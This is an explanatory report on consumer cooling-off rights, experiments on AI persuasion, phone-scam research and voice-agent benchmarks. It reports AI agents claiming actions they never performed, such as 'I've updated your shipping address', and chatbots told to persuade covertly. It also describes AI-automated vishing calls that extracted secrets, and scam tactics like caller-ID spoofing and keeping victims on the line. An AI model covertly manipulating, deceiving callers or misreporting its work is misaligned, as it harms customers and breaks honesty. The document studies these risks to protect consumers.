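The European Union and the United Kingdom give consumers more time, letting them withdraw from most distance contracts, including phone sales, within 14 days without giving a reason. This applies whether the seller was a person or an AI. For goods, the period runs from delivery. If the seller fails to mention the right, it can last up to a year longer. EU countries may also require written agreement before a phone sale binds the consumer, so that the consumer makes the final decision outside the call.

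But the exceptions include some things people are likely to ask a voice agent for. Consumers have no such right for hotel rooms, car hire or leisure events booked for a set date, or for goods made to their specifications. They can also lose it once a company has fully carried out a service at their request. Because the right is against the seller, it is also of little use if the caller was a criminal.

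Few people seem to use these rights. Jeff Sovern, an American law professor, surveyed sellers who must offer a cooling-off period, and reported in 2014 that their customers rarely cancelled. Many buyers may have been content. Others may not have known about the right, missed the deadline or thought the refund too much trouble, and some people defend a choice once they have made it. A survey of sellers cannot separate these explanations, and it cannot count any bad sales that the rule discouraged sellers from attempting. In an experiment with AI sellers, researchers told buyers exactly how the seller had influenced them and then let them choose again, which comes closer to separating the explanations.

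### When the seller is an AI

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one from a real catalogue. Participants would receive their chosen book after the study. A computer had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so these were no better than the rest. A person choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page. The others typed to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models and showed books in a row they could swipe through.

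| Condition | How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement | Near the top of the results, without a label | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement | First in the row, with a neutral description | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | The model had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, explicit persuasion | As above, with a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
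| Chat, subtle persuasion | The model had instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

Moving from search to chat made little difference by itself, and the gap between those two conditions could be due to chance. Instructing the model to persuade made a large difference. Labels barely helped, as the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant. Hiding the intent reduced the model's influence somewhat, but the model was still far more effective than placement alone, and only 14.6% of those participants reported any bias. Most people never became suspicious, but those who did were usually right about which books the model had promoted.

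Afterwards, participants could keep their book or swap it for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between conditions, so the persuaded buyers seem to have valued their books about as much as the others. Salvi and colleagues then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion condition, against 1.2 points for search. The drop in the persuasion conditions was only roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book, even though reversing the choice took no effort and participants had just learned what the chatbot was doing.

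Persuasion may have done little harm, since most people liked what they got. Or a person who has been talked into something may no longer be a good check on it, which would also help explain why so few buyers cancel. The experiment does not show which interpretation is right. The book was worth only about a dollar, and people might look harder at a two-year contract. Salvi and colleagues also did not compare people given different amounts of time to answer, so the result concerns persuasion in general, not the pace of a conversation.

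*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) does address pace. The researchers paired 6,923 people with AI or human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations. In the main experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the change in rating with the change after a conversation on a neutral topic. The persuaders did not say whether they were human.

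The AI moved opinions by about 13 points, more than any of the human groups did. Ordinary online workers moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. Debaters who came back after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said in their place moved opinions by 9.7 points.

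The AI also answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to about 55 words and 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. They attribute this to the AI making fewer factual claims, down from about 37 per conversation to 12. More claims predicted more persuasion, whether or not the claims were true. People were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may have given people less chance to think of counterarguments.

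That suggestion is important for oversight, but the experiment does not establish it. The researchers slowed the AI and shortened its messages at the same time, so the delay alone may have contributed little. A slower AI that still made 37 claims might persuade people just as well.

A further experiment also found an effect on giving real money. People could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and AI raised the average gift by 21 pence over a neutral chat. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity raised it by about 7 pence. When the researchers contacted people again some months later, most of the change in opinion had faded, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect on giving. A cooling-off period would help a buyer only if their enthusiasm faded before the period ended, and the follow-ups came too late to show whether that happens within 14 days.

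### Would a voice persuade more than text?

Both AI experiments used typed conversations, so their results may not carry over to speech. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research suggesting that people may be more or less persuasive when others can hear or see them. In one of those studies, Schroeder, Kardas and Epley found that people judged someone they disagreed with to be more thoughtful when they heard that person's argument than when they read it. This finding is about impressions of the speaker, and a better impression does not always change a decision.

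The studies closest to persuasion found small effects or none. Wittenberg and colleagues found that political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text. Santoro and colleagues found that adding attentive, non-judgmental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive. None of these studies compared how many people accept the same offer from an AI when it is spoken and when it is written, which would settle the question for voice agents.

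Speech would probably change the AI's main advantage over human persuaders. At an ordinary rate of about 150 words a minute, the AI's average reply would take nearly two minutes to say, and few customers would listen that long without interrupting. A debater's 54 words, which took a minute and a half to type, would take about 22 seconds to speak. When both speak aloud, an AI and a person can therefore deliver information at similar rates, so the gap between them might shrink.

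This does not necessarily make a customer on the phone safer. The slowed-down AI took 92 seconds to deliver 55 words in typed form, and it already persuaded as well as a coached debater. A voice agent could still say those 55 words in 22 seconds. The customer would also have no label to look at, so they would have to hear that a product is sponsored and remember it when the question came.

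## What does research on phone scams show?

Phone scammers rush people much as some salespeople do, but they also lie about who they are and try to stop their victims from checking. Researchers have learned about these methods from victims' accounts, and some have placed fake scam calls to see how people respond.

Americans reported losing about $16 billion to fraud across all channels in 2025, the highest total on record, according to the Federal Trade Commission. Imposter scams, where a criminal poses as a bank, a government office or someone else the victim trusts, made up $3.5 billion of that. Security Boulevard's *U.S. Consumers Lost $2.1 Billion in Social Media Scams in 2025* (2026) reports that scams that began with a phone call cost $1.1 billion, about half as much as those that began on social media.

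A single phone scam tends to cost the victim more, though. Fox Business' *Older Americans lost up to $81.5B in the past year* gives the median loss for older adults as $2,210 when a scam began with a call and $650 when it began on social media. People aged 80 and over reported losing more in total to scams that began with a call in 2025 than to those that began with any other form of contact, according to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026). True losses are probably much higher, because only 4.8% of fraud victims in one study the FTC cites complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau.

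None of these figures show how many of the callers were AI. The FBI put 2025 losses to AI-related scams at $893 million, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. That total includes losses from calls in the cloned voice of a relative in distress, but also from investment schemes that use deepfakes (convincing AI-made fakes).

### How the caller stays in control

*Mixed Methods Analysis of Consumer Fraud Reports of the Social Security Administration* (DeLiema and Witt, 2021) examines 600 reports of a phone scam filed with the FTC between 2018 and 2020, 450 of them from people who had lost money. The scam usually starts with a recorded message warning people that the government is about to suspend their Social Security number, which Americans use as an identity number. Anyone who presses 1 reaches a live caller who poses as an official and accuses them of drug trafficking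 or money laundering. The caller then tells them to protect their savings by turning them into gift cards or cryptocurrency. Victims of this scam typically lost $1,500, according to *How Scammers Use Emotions to Persuade*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College.

The callers said the matter was urgent and gave one instruction after another, which left people little time to think. One victim described the caller as "always in my ear".

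The callers also responded to doubts as soon as people raised them. When one person asked for proof, the caller had them search online for a phone number, and the search led to the real Social Security website. Many people who resisted got another call, this time from a supposed police officer who threatened immediate arrest. In 44 of the 600 reports, the callers already had personal details such as an address.

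British victims describe similar conversations. *The Psychology of Scams*, from the British consumer organisation Which?, draws on a research agency's 2022 interviews with 20 people whom scammers had tricked into making bank transfers. Not all of these scams happened by phone, but Ruth's did. She thought she was talking to her bank's fraud department, and she asked how she could know that the caller was not a fraudster. He called it a good question and listed her recent purchases. She sent £9,000 to what he called a safe account. On a call, a scammer can answer a victim's suspicions before the victim thinks of asking anyone else.

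Aliyah, a 19-year-old student, was told by her caller to compare his number with the one on her bank's website, and the two matched. But callers can "spoof" a number, which means making a false one appear on the other person's phone, so the match did not prove that her bank was calling. To find out, she needed to hang up and dial the bank's number herself.

Callers also kept people from talking to anyone else. The Social Security impostors told victims that the law forbade them to hang up, mute the call or put it on speaker. Aliyah asked her sister to leave the room after the caller noticed that somebody was with her and said the matter was private. The Consumer Federation of America's *Take Control of the Call to Avoid Scams and Abuse* (2020) relays a report from a consumer agency in Cuyahoga County, Ohio, that scammers there were keeping people on the phone while they went to the bank or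 bought gift cards, and telling them what to say if a teller or cashier asked questions.

Some ordinary businesses do this too. The Consumer Federation of America describes a disabled man in Massachusetts who wanted to buy a scooter for $1,999. A woman from the finance company kept him on the line while the paperwork reached his inbox, then told him to skip to the last page and initial some boxes. He had the paperwork in front of him but looked at the part she chose, and he learned only afterwards that he had agreed to a lease costing about $5,500.

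Bank warnings can fail in the same way. Ruth's bank showed her several screens before it sent the money, including a fraud warning, but her caller told her what each screen would show and what to press. Aliyah's caller said a warning would appear with her first payment and he would remove it for the next one. Banks often drop this warning after a customer's first payment to an account, so his prediction came true and made him seem to control her account. A second channel, such as a banking app, therefore protects people less if a scammer is still on the phone explaining what it shows.

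### Who interrupts a scam

Many people in DeLiema and Witt's reports stopped because someone else stepped in. One customer was trying to buy six more gift cards when a supermarket manager asked what they were for. The customer said they were for the children, which was the answer the scammer had supplied. The manager asked whether someone had told them to say that, and the customer pointed at the phone and nodded. Another person grew suspicious and rang the police on a landline while the scammer was still on the other phone. Others broke down after hours of driving from shop to shop and told a friend or relative. When people reached the police or real Social Security staff, the person they spoke to always told them it was a scam.

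Help often failed or came too late. One bank teller noticed that something was wrong, but the customer still withdrew $1,500 and lost it. Most reports mentioned no intervention by shop staff, even when people had visited six or more shops and spent $1,000 in each. Scammers could redeem a gift card within minutes of the purchase, which left almost no time to undo the payment. The reports cannot show how often an interruption works, because people who stop early may never file a report.

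A customer could ask a bank's voice agent to send money while a scammer listens on another phone, which would put the agent in the teller's position. The agent could ask the supermarket manager's question, but it could not see a nod, and the customer might be afraid to answer aloud. Letting the customer answer silently, by pressing a key or tapping a screen, would at least make an honest answer possible.

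### Fake calls to older adults

Victims' reports leave out people who never noticed the fraud or were too ashamed to mention it. Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, avoided this problem by running a fake scam. The researchers came from Rush University Medical Center in Chicago and the education foundation of FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms. They invented a government agency, the US Retirement Protection Task Force, and in late 2021 contacted 644 participants in a long-running study of ageing, with an average age of almost 86.

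Everyone was due to get two letters, and people with a known email address also got emails. A live agent tried to phone each person twice. The agent reported suspicious activity on the person's retirement-benefits file and asked whether they had authorised the change.

| Response | People | Went along with it |
|---|---|---|
| Answered one of the agent's calls | 186 | 94 (51%) |
| Phoned the number in the letter or email | 17 | 12 (71%) |
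| Neither | 441 | – |

In total, 106 people went along with the scam, or "converted", in the researchers' term. That is about 16% of everyone they contacted.

The definition of converting was broad. It covered anyone who talked to the agent without showing scepticism, anyone who confirmed that they had not changed their account, name or address, and anyone who gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. Scepticism included asking what the agency was or refusing to let the agent record the call. A person who said "no, I haven't changed anything" and hung up could therefore count as converted after revealing very little.

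Nearly three-quarters of the 106 gave some personal information, and close to 5% of all 644 people, or about 30, gave the four digits. Yu and colleagues expect a real scam to succeed more often, because criminals use the names of real agencies.

Dementia does not explain most of these results. Only 15 of the 106 people who went along had it, about the same proportion as among those who never answered. The people who went along knew less about scams on average than the sceptics, and they still scored lowest when the researchers left out everyone with dementia.

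The gap between 71% and 51% doesn't show that phoning in makes people easier to deceive. Only 17 people phoned in, so the gap could be due to chance. They had also selected themselves, since anyone who distrusted the letter had little reason to call. People who call to sort out a problem will also naturally say that they did not make the change, which was enough to meet the definition.

Even so, these people had the time that a pressured call takes away. They read the letter with nobody talking to them and could have waited a day, shown it to a relative or looked up the agency, but 12 of them still went along with the agent. Extra time does little for someone who still decides to ring the scammer, and calling back helps only if the person finds the number independently. The letter may have given other people enough time to see through it, but the study cannot distinguish those who considered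 and rejected it from those who never opened it.

### Ten versions of a recorded call

*Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (Tu, Doupé and colleagues, 2019) tested which features make a scam call work. During one week in March 2017, the researchers sent automated calls to 3,000 work phones at Arizona State University, 300 for each of ten versions of the call. A recording asked the listener to press 1 to continue and then to enter the last four digits of their Social Security number, which criminals can use for identity fraud. The researchers did not store the digits and told people immediately afterwards that the call was part of a study.

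In the standard version, the call came from a Washington, DC number. A synthetic male voice with an American accent claimed to be from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, and mentioned a lawsuit. The other versions changed one or more of these features. The researchers counted people as "possibly tricked" if they entered at least one digit, unless they said afterwards that the call had not convinced them.

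| Version | Entered digits | Possibly tricked |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRS call | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| IRS, toll-free number | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| IRS, local number | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| IRS, synthetic female voice | 4.3% | 3.3% |
| IRS, unclaimed tax return instead of a lawsuit | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| IRS, human voice with an American accent | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| IRS, human voice with an Indian accent | 3.0% | 1.0% |
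| University withholding pay, local number | 10.0% | 7.0% |
| Same, with "W-2 Administration" as the caller's name | 11.7% | 10.3% |
| University paying a bonus, local number | 7.3% | 6.0% |

Across all ten versions, 8.5% of recipients pressed 1, 4.9% entered digits and 3.7% were possibly tricked. Most calls reached voicemail, so the rates among people who listened must have been higher.

The caller's supposed identity made the largest difference. Two versions of the call that claimed to be from the IRS together tricked 0.5% of recipients, while the payroll and bonus versions from the university tricked 6.5%. The phone number may explain part of that gap, because those IRS calls showed a Washington number and the university calls showed a local one. But when both showed a local number, the university call about withheld pay still tricked 7.0% of recipients, while the IRS call about a tax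 lawsuit tricked only 2.0%. People who saw through the IRS calls mostly said that the IRS doesn't phone people like this. A call about pay from their own employer gave recipients less reason for doubt.

The effect of caller ID was less clear. Calls displaying a toll-free number tricked significantly more people than calls displaying a Washington number. The rate was 10.3% when a name was displayed, "W-2 Administration" (after an American tax form), and 7.0% when it wasn't, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The paper's abstract nevertheless presents spoofed caller ID as a significant factor. Three listeners said they had trusted the call partly because it came from a university number, although none of the calls displayed one.

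### When the caller is an AI

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) studied how people respond when an AI carries out "vishing", or phishing by voice. The researchers asked 240 people to play a secretary at an invented company and gave them made-up information about it. Each participant took three calls without knowing that the callers were AI. Two calls were harmless. In the other, the caller tried to get the chief executive's direct number, or the secretary's password or Social Security number. Before the calls, the researchers divided the participants into four groups of 60 and gave each group a stronger warning than the last.

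| Instructions to the participant | Disclosed the information |
|---|---|
| Be professional | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Secretaries should not give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| As above, with examples of what to protect | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| Be careful; phone scammers have already deceived this company | 20 of 60 (33%) |

Warnings seem to have helped a lot, but a third of the most strongly warned group still gave the information away. They had heard the warning only minutes earlier, so it was much more recent than workplace training usually is. However, they were protecting a fictional company's secrets, and people might guard their own bank details more closely. The researchers also recruited the groups one after another, so part of the difference between them may come from who signed up for each.

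Of the 116 participants who did not disclose the information, 48 put the caller off without refusing, for instance by offering to transfer the call to a colleague or asking for an email. The AI caller then hung up, but a more persistent one might have kept trying.

Longer calls ended in disclosure less often, possibly because people used the time to become suspicious. But resistance may instead have made the calls longer, since a call is short when someone gives up a password at once and longer when they argue. Figueiredo and colleagues did not include human callers, so their results cannot show whether an AI deceives people more effectively than a person does.

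Recognising an AI voice is also difficult. In Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues' *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people heard 16 clips of scam calls, each 10 to 15 seconds long. Half were AI voices and half were people reading the same scripts. Listeners identified 37.5% correctly. Because they could answer "unsure" and this counted as wrong, 50% is not a fair comparison, although Bhatti and colleagues call the result worse than guessing. A measure of how well listeners distinguished AI from human voices was near zero, which is better evidence that they could not tell them apart. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight AI clips and "AI" for five of the eight human clips.

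Many listeners took pauses, "um" and emotion as signs of a human speaker, but the AI clips contained all of these. The study was small and used short recordings, whereas in a longer call people could ask questions and listen to the answers. Even correctly guessing whether a voice was AI would not tell them whether to trust the caller, because honest companies use AI voices and many scammers are human.

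### Is the speed to blame?

None of these studies varied the pace of a live call. Yu and colleagues used one approach for everyone, Tu and colleagues played recordings, and Figueiredo and colleagues varied the warnings. Bhatti and colleagues included calm and urgent versions of each clip, but asked only whether the voice was human, not whether the listener would obey it. A 2025 fraud experiment that set time limits tests the effect of pace more directly. Real scams combine haste with authority, fear and isolation, and the existing studies only partly separate these factors.

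A scam call can succeed with a believable identity and no live caller. The university recordings could not answer doubts, react to hesitation or stop anyone from hanging up, but some people still entered their digits. A live caller may well persuade more people. About 5% of people gave up digits in both the Rush and the university experiments, but these rates can't be compared because the people, the stories and the chance of anyone answering were too different.

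The evidence on fear is mixed. Just over half of DeLiema and Witt's 600 reports mentioned a threat of arrest. Words such as "scared" and "panicked" appeared in 63 reports, and 94% of those came from people who had lost money, compared with 75% of the whole sample. But victims wrote reports about twice as long as other people's, which gave them more room to describe their feelings, and losing money is frightening in itself. In the university experiment, messages meant to frighten people tricked 23 out of 600 and messages offering a reward tricked 19, a difference that could be due to chance. Ruth told her interviewer she had felt calm because she thought her bank had the problem under control.

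Oliver's case is the clearest example of haste among the Which? interviews. He was hurrying to a work meeting when a caller who claimed to be from the British tax authority demanded payment, and he transferred £600 partly to get off the phone. Even in this case, the caller's claimed authority and threat of prison added to the time pressure.

Isolation seems to explain some cases better than speed does. The Social Security victims who drove from shop to shop had hours to change their minds, but the caller stayed on the phone the whole time. Lyla, another Which? interviewee, had even longer. A scammer who had taken over her sister's phone number messaged her about an investment over a week or two. She kept meaning to ring her sister, but she was working 12-hour shifts and forgot, and she lost £3,000. No live caller was rushing her, but she discovered the fraud only when she saw her sister in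 person.

For voice agents, this suggests that slower speech or longer pauses would do little to protect a person who stays on the line with a deceptive caller. Hanging up and reaching someone independent is more promising, and payment holds and trusted contacts are based on the same reasoning. Companies can make this easier by having their honest voice agents invite customers to hang up and call the number on their bank card. If honest agents instead insist that a matter cannot wait, customers will find it harder to treat the same demand from a scammer as a warning sign.

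## How do voice agents act on speech wrongly or too early?

A customer can lose money if a voice agent mishears them or acts before they have finished speaking, even if nobody is deceiving or rushing them. Such customers need time to catch the mistake more than time to decide. Researchers have tested voice agents for these errors, mostly with recorded or simulated callers and simulated shops, airlines and banks. Their results apply to spoken AI more directly than studies of human conversation do, though a live service can fail in ways that a simulated one does not.

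### From sound to consequence

Suppose a customer tells a banking agent, "Send four hundred to Dana, no, to Dan." The system has to complete seven steps:

1. Recognise the words. "Dana" and "Dan" differ by one short vowel.
2. Interpret them. "No, to Dan" replaces Dana, and a system that takes it as an addition will pay both.
3. Commit to that interpretation once the evidence is good enough.
4. Establish that this speaker has the authority to send this amount from this account.
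5. Execute the payment, which means that the bank carries it out, beyond the agent asking for it.
6. Check that the right payment appears in the account, and only once.
7. Tell the customer what the check found.

Xu and colleagues stress that success at one step is not evidence of success at the next. An agent can choose the right tool but never run it, and a service can accept a request but carry out only part of it. Recognition errors also differ greatly in their consequences. For example, the only wrong word in a transcript may be the payee's name.

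Speed matters most at the third step, the commitment boundary, which need not fall when the customer seems to have stopped speaking. A system may start reasoning before the speaker finishes, as long as it can discard the result. It may also wait well past the end of the speech if it is unsure who spoke or what they meant. Developers have a reason to start early because it can shorten response times. In one system that Xu and colleagues cite, predicting the end of a turn up to 2.56 seconds ahead cut the average response time by about half a second but used 28% more computation.

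### "Send four hundred to Dana, no, to Dan"

The table shows how two agents handle this request. One sends a payment as soon as it has a complete instruction, and the other holds every payment until the customer has been silent for one second. The times are invented.

| Time | Customer | Agent that sends at once | Agent that holds payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Starts speaking | Listens | Listens |
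| 1,400 ms | Finishes "Send four hundred to Dana" and pauses | Has a payee and an amount | Has a payee and an amount |
| 1,600 ms | Still silent | Sends the bank a €400 payment to Dana | Prepares the same payment but keeps it |
| 1,900 ms | Starts to say "no, to Dan" | Cannot take the payment back by itself | Stops the countdown |
| 2,600 ms | Finishes "Dan" | Has a new request and an old payment to undo | Replaces Dana with Dan in the draft |
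| 3,600 ms | Silent for one second | Says "Done, four hundred to Dan" | Sends €400 to Dan |

At 1,600 ms, both agents have heard a complete request followed by 200 ms of silence, about as long as a human listener needs to recognise that someone has stopped. Both could reasonably conclude that the customer had finished. Answering a question about the weather at that point would have done no harm, but an agent needs more evidence than a short silence before it makes a payment.

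How the system must handle the correction depends on how far the payment has gone. Before it contacts the bank to pay, it can look up Dana's account number, check the balance and draft the payment, because it can discard all of that. It should hold back the payment itself and avoid storing Dana as the intended payee, since a later request could rely on that record.

Once the bank has the instruction, the application must cancel that payment and check whether the cancellation worked. If it just pays Dan as well, the customer may be €800 down. If the money has already reached Dana, the payment can no longer be cancelled. Somebody has to get the money back, and the customer needs to know that straight away.

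Completing tasks and recovering from interruptions are separate abilities. Xu and colleagues describe a test of 27 model configurations in 45 simulated conversations with interruptions. The system that completed the most tasks was not the one that recovered best. They also describe MIRA, a robot that plans its movements further ahead than it releases them, so an interruption can cancel everything except a short stretch already under way. An application can't release a payment bit by bit like this, but it can prepare the payment early and delay sending it.

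The one-second hold works here because the customer paused for only half a second. If a customer took 1.5 seconds to realise they meant Dan, the payment would already have gone through.

### Callers who correct themselves

Voice agents sometimes call tools before the speaker has finished. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) played 100 recorded requests to six voice systems that could call simulated tools for travel, finance, housing and shopping. The recordings, made by twelve people, included natural pauses, fillers and changes of mind. Among the five systems that each used a single speech-to-speech model, the rate of these early calls ranged from 10.8% for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime to 41.6% for xAI's Grok.

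In one recording, the speaker asked for flights to Rome on 1 June, then changed the city to Milan and the date to 3 June. Google's Gemini Live 3.1 called the flight search 2,270 ms before the speaker finished, and searched for flights to Rome. GPT-Realtime made its call 2,550 ms after the speaker finished and got both corrections right. In the invented Dana example, the agent sends its payment 1,000 ms before the speaker finishes, which is less premature than Gemini's call in this recording.

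A late tool call can also be wrong. The sixth system, a cascade, made its first call 1,790 ms after the speaker finished but still used Rome. Its speech recogniser had finalised the transcript before the correction arrived, so the language model never received the new city.

GPT-Realtime got the most self-correction requests entirely right, at 58.8%, and the cascade got the fewest, at 17.6%. Only 21 of the 100 scenarios tested self-correction, so each one changes a score by about five percentage points. OpenAI, Google and xAI have all released newer voice models since.

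The early-call rates also overstate the danger somewhat, because a flight search, which changes nothing, counts the same as a change to someone's automatic payments. An agent that searches for flights to Rome too soon can search again for Milan, but one that buys the ticket too soon would have to cancel the booking and perhaps pay a fee.

Voice agents seem to lose some accuracy when they act faster. Xu and colleagues report that DuplexSLA, a model that writes tool calls while people are still talking, got 85.6% right with a delay of 0.65 seconds, compared with 91.3% for a cascade that took 2.77 seconds. The two systems differ in more than their timing, so waiting may not explain the whole gap. Two extra seconds is a short wait when the agent is making a payment.

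Newer tests come closer to the case of a customer who says "no" after the agent has begun. In *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026), simulated users withdraw a request, change its priority or add another while the agent is still working. Some also interrupt the agent while it is announcing a result, which tests whether it can answer them and then finish what it was saying.

### Does the test check the call or the account?

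Lin and colleagues counted a system as successful if it called exactly the expected tools with the right details. This shows which actions the system requested, but not what a real bank would have done. Their automated judge also accepted any number within 5% of the right one, so a payment of €415 could be accepted when the correct amount was €400. OpenAI used the same type of test for GPT-Live-1 and also scored the sequence of calls.

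*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents on 278 customer-service tasks, such as exchanging a jigsaw puzzle, changing a flight or sorting out a phone bill. Simulated customers phoned the agent, which passed a task only if the company's database ended up in the correct state. Voice models from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed 31 to 51% of tasks in clean audio, and 26 to 38% with background noise, varied accents and interruptions. GPT-5, working in text, completed 85%.

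Those voice scores are now out of date. *𝜏-voice*, from Sierra, the customer-service company where three of the test's four creators work, shows the best result rising from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. By December, Phonic 1.1 led Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* with 82.8%, followed by Phonic 1 (79.9%), Gemini 4 Live (75.0%), GPT-Live-1 paired with GPT-6 Astra (74.5%) and Grok Voice 3.0 (71.6%). Artificial Analysis said in November that the GPT-Live-1 score comes from a single trial. Artificial Analysis runs the test itself, so its figures may differ slightly from Sierra's.

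It also moved to a new version of the test in December, and Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* warns that the two versions are not comparable. The scores above appear to come from the original version, because the scores for models listed in November have not changed.

The leading voice model has therefore almost caught up with GPT-5's text score, but it still fails about one task in six. An agent also fails if it gives up or does nothing, so this is not the rate of wrong payments. The simulation is also easier than real calls in some ways. Ray and colleagues note that their simulated customers are more patient than real ones and have perfect memories, and that the tools respond instantly. A customer therefore has no time to stop an action once it has started.

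Another measure on the same leaderboard uses live human callers, who ask an agent to do things like book a dental check-up or order two pizzas and a side dish for under $45. Artificial Analysis counts a success if the agent made the correct final tool call, even if it made mistakes in supporting steps. Gemini 3.8 Live scored 94.6% on this measure and only 30.1% on *τ-Voice*. The gap is due to both simpler tasks and a looser check. Still, anyone who saw only the higher score would get a misleading impression of how the model handles a complicated account.

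Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) reports a score of 82.0% on the company's own adaptation of *τ-Voice*, up from 78.4% for the previous model. In this adaptation, the agent takes turns with the caller and replies in text, so it never has to manage overlapping speech. The format seems to matter a lot, because Artificial Analysis reports scores of 54.6% and 35.9% for two variants of the previous model on the full-duplex test, where both sides can speak at once.

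| Test | Caller | What it checks | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Recorded people | The tool calls and their details | 60.0% (April 2026) |
| *τ-Voice* | Simulated, full-duplex | The final state of the database | 82.8% (December 2026) |
| Artificial Analysis, task success | Live people | The final tool call | 94.8% (December 2026) |
| Alibaba's adaptation of *τ-Voice* | Simulated, turn by turn | Task success, with replies in text | 82.0% (2026) |

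A check of the final state can miss a mistake that the agent later undid, such as a payment that went to Dana and came back. When Alibaba trains its model, it therefore also rejects any change outside a permitted list and checks the conversation for requirements such as confirming the details first. In some of its training tasks the agent should refuse, so the right outcome is no change. A real account can change while the customer is talking, but *DuplexWorld* (2026), which grades the resulting state in six simulated worlds, points out that nothing happens between utterances in earlier tests.

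### Other people's voices

The correction in the Dana example might have come from someone other than the customer. If her son says "no, to Dan" about who gets the last biscuit, an agent that attributes his words to her will redirect the payment.

Early-2026 voice models often failed to ignore sounds that needed no response. Ray and colleagues had simulated callers cough, say "mm-hmm" and talk to someone else in the room. On average, OpenAI's model ignored these sounds 6% of the time, Google's 54% and xAI's 57%. In one harmless case, the customer said "Give me a moment" to another person, and the agent broke off its question to tell the customer to take their time.

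On a separate test of overlapping speech, Alibaba's new model replied to background speech 13% of the time, down from 73% for its predecessor. The test counted replies, so it does not measure how often a stray remark would change a payment.

Software can check whether a voice matches a stored sample or identify which member of a household is talking, but neither check establishes what that person is allowed to do. A family's smart speaker may correctly identify a teenager who doesn't have permission to send €400. Voice matching can also accept the wrong person, because a caller using a cloned voice may match the customer's sample.

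Xu and colleagues want to separate the component that decides on an action from the one that carries it out, and to pass the speaker's identity and the limits of their permission between the two. None of the evaluations they reviewed tested refused, expired, unclear and withdrawn permissions together in spoken conversation while counting both unsafe actions and correct refusals. High task-completion scores don't show that an agent handles these cases safely, because most task-completion tests reward it for doing what the caller asks.

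### Accents, pauses and slow speakers

Some customers face more of these errors than others. When Ray and colleagues gave callers a range of accents in the retail tasks, the success rate fell from 48% to 30% for xAI's model and from 71% to 60% for OpenAI's, but only from 45% to 44% for Google's. The accents were synthetic, so these drops are only a rough guide, and newer models may do better.

Many calls failed at the identity check because agents got names and email addresses wrong, even when callers spelled them out, and could do nothing else without them. A failed check protects the account from a wrong payment, but it also leaves the customer without help.

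Average accuracy can hide this type of error. Xu and colleagues cite research that found systems got many task-critical words wrong in clinical speech mixing two languages, even when overall recognition looked acceptable. Artificial Analysis has introduced a more demanding test, *τ-Entity*, in which an agent phones someone to get one item, such as a name, phone number, address or medicine. The agent scores only if it records the item correctly in all three audio conditions, including heavy line noise.

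Agents also cut people off. Under realistic conditions, xAI's early-2026 model spoke before the caller had finished about 84 times per 100 turns, compared with 21 for Google's and 14 for OpenAI's. In Lin and colleagues' recordings, a pause in the middle of a request was among the harder problems. Grok and Ultravox, an openly available model, each completed only a third of the requests that contained one.

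The one-second hold on payments has the same weakness as any rule based on silence. It protects a fluent speaker who corrects a slip at once, but it can end before someone who stammers, or who needs two seconds to find a name, has made the correction.

Some newer systems also check whether the words so far make a complete request. This would help with "Send four hundred to…", which still needs a name, but not with "Send four hundred to Dana", which is a complete request for the wrong payment.

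Lin and colleagues grouped their results by type of hesitation, not by speaker, so the scores do not show how these agents would treat a customer who stammers throughout a call. A bank could learn little from an average over fluent callers about whether its holding time suits that customer.

### Why "done" may be wrong

A spoken confirmation may reflect what the system expected to happen rather than what did. The agent that sent €400 to Dana has since heard the customer correct the name to Dan. If the bank's software reports only that a payment succeeded, the agent can say "Done, four hundred to Dan." The customer hears the right name and has no reason to object, even though the money went to Dana.

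Ray and colleagues found an agent that told a simulated customer "I've updated your shipping address" without having called any tool. Their two raters examined 91 failed calls and blamed the agent for 77 of them. In 12 of those 77, the first critical error was a hallucination, in which the agent made something up. In the Rome and Milan case, Lin and colleagues' automated judge passed Grok's spoken reply even though the tool calls behind it contained the wrong details.

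Gemini Live 3.1 gave no spoken reply in 22 of Lin and colleagues' 100 scenarios, but it had called tools in 86% of those 22. A customer who hears nothing may reasonably repeat the request. If the request was for a payment, a system that treats the repetition as new could make the same payment twice.

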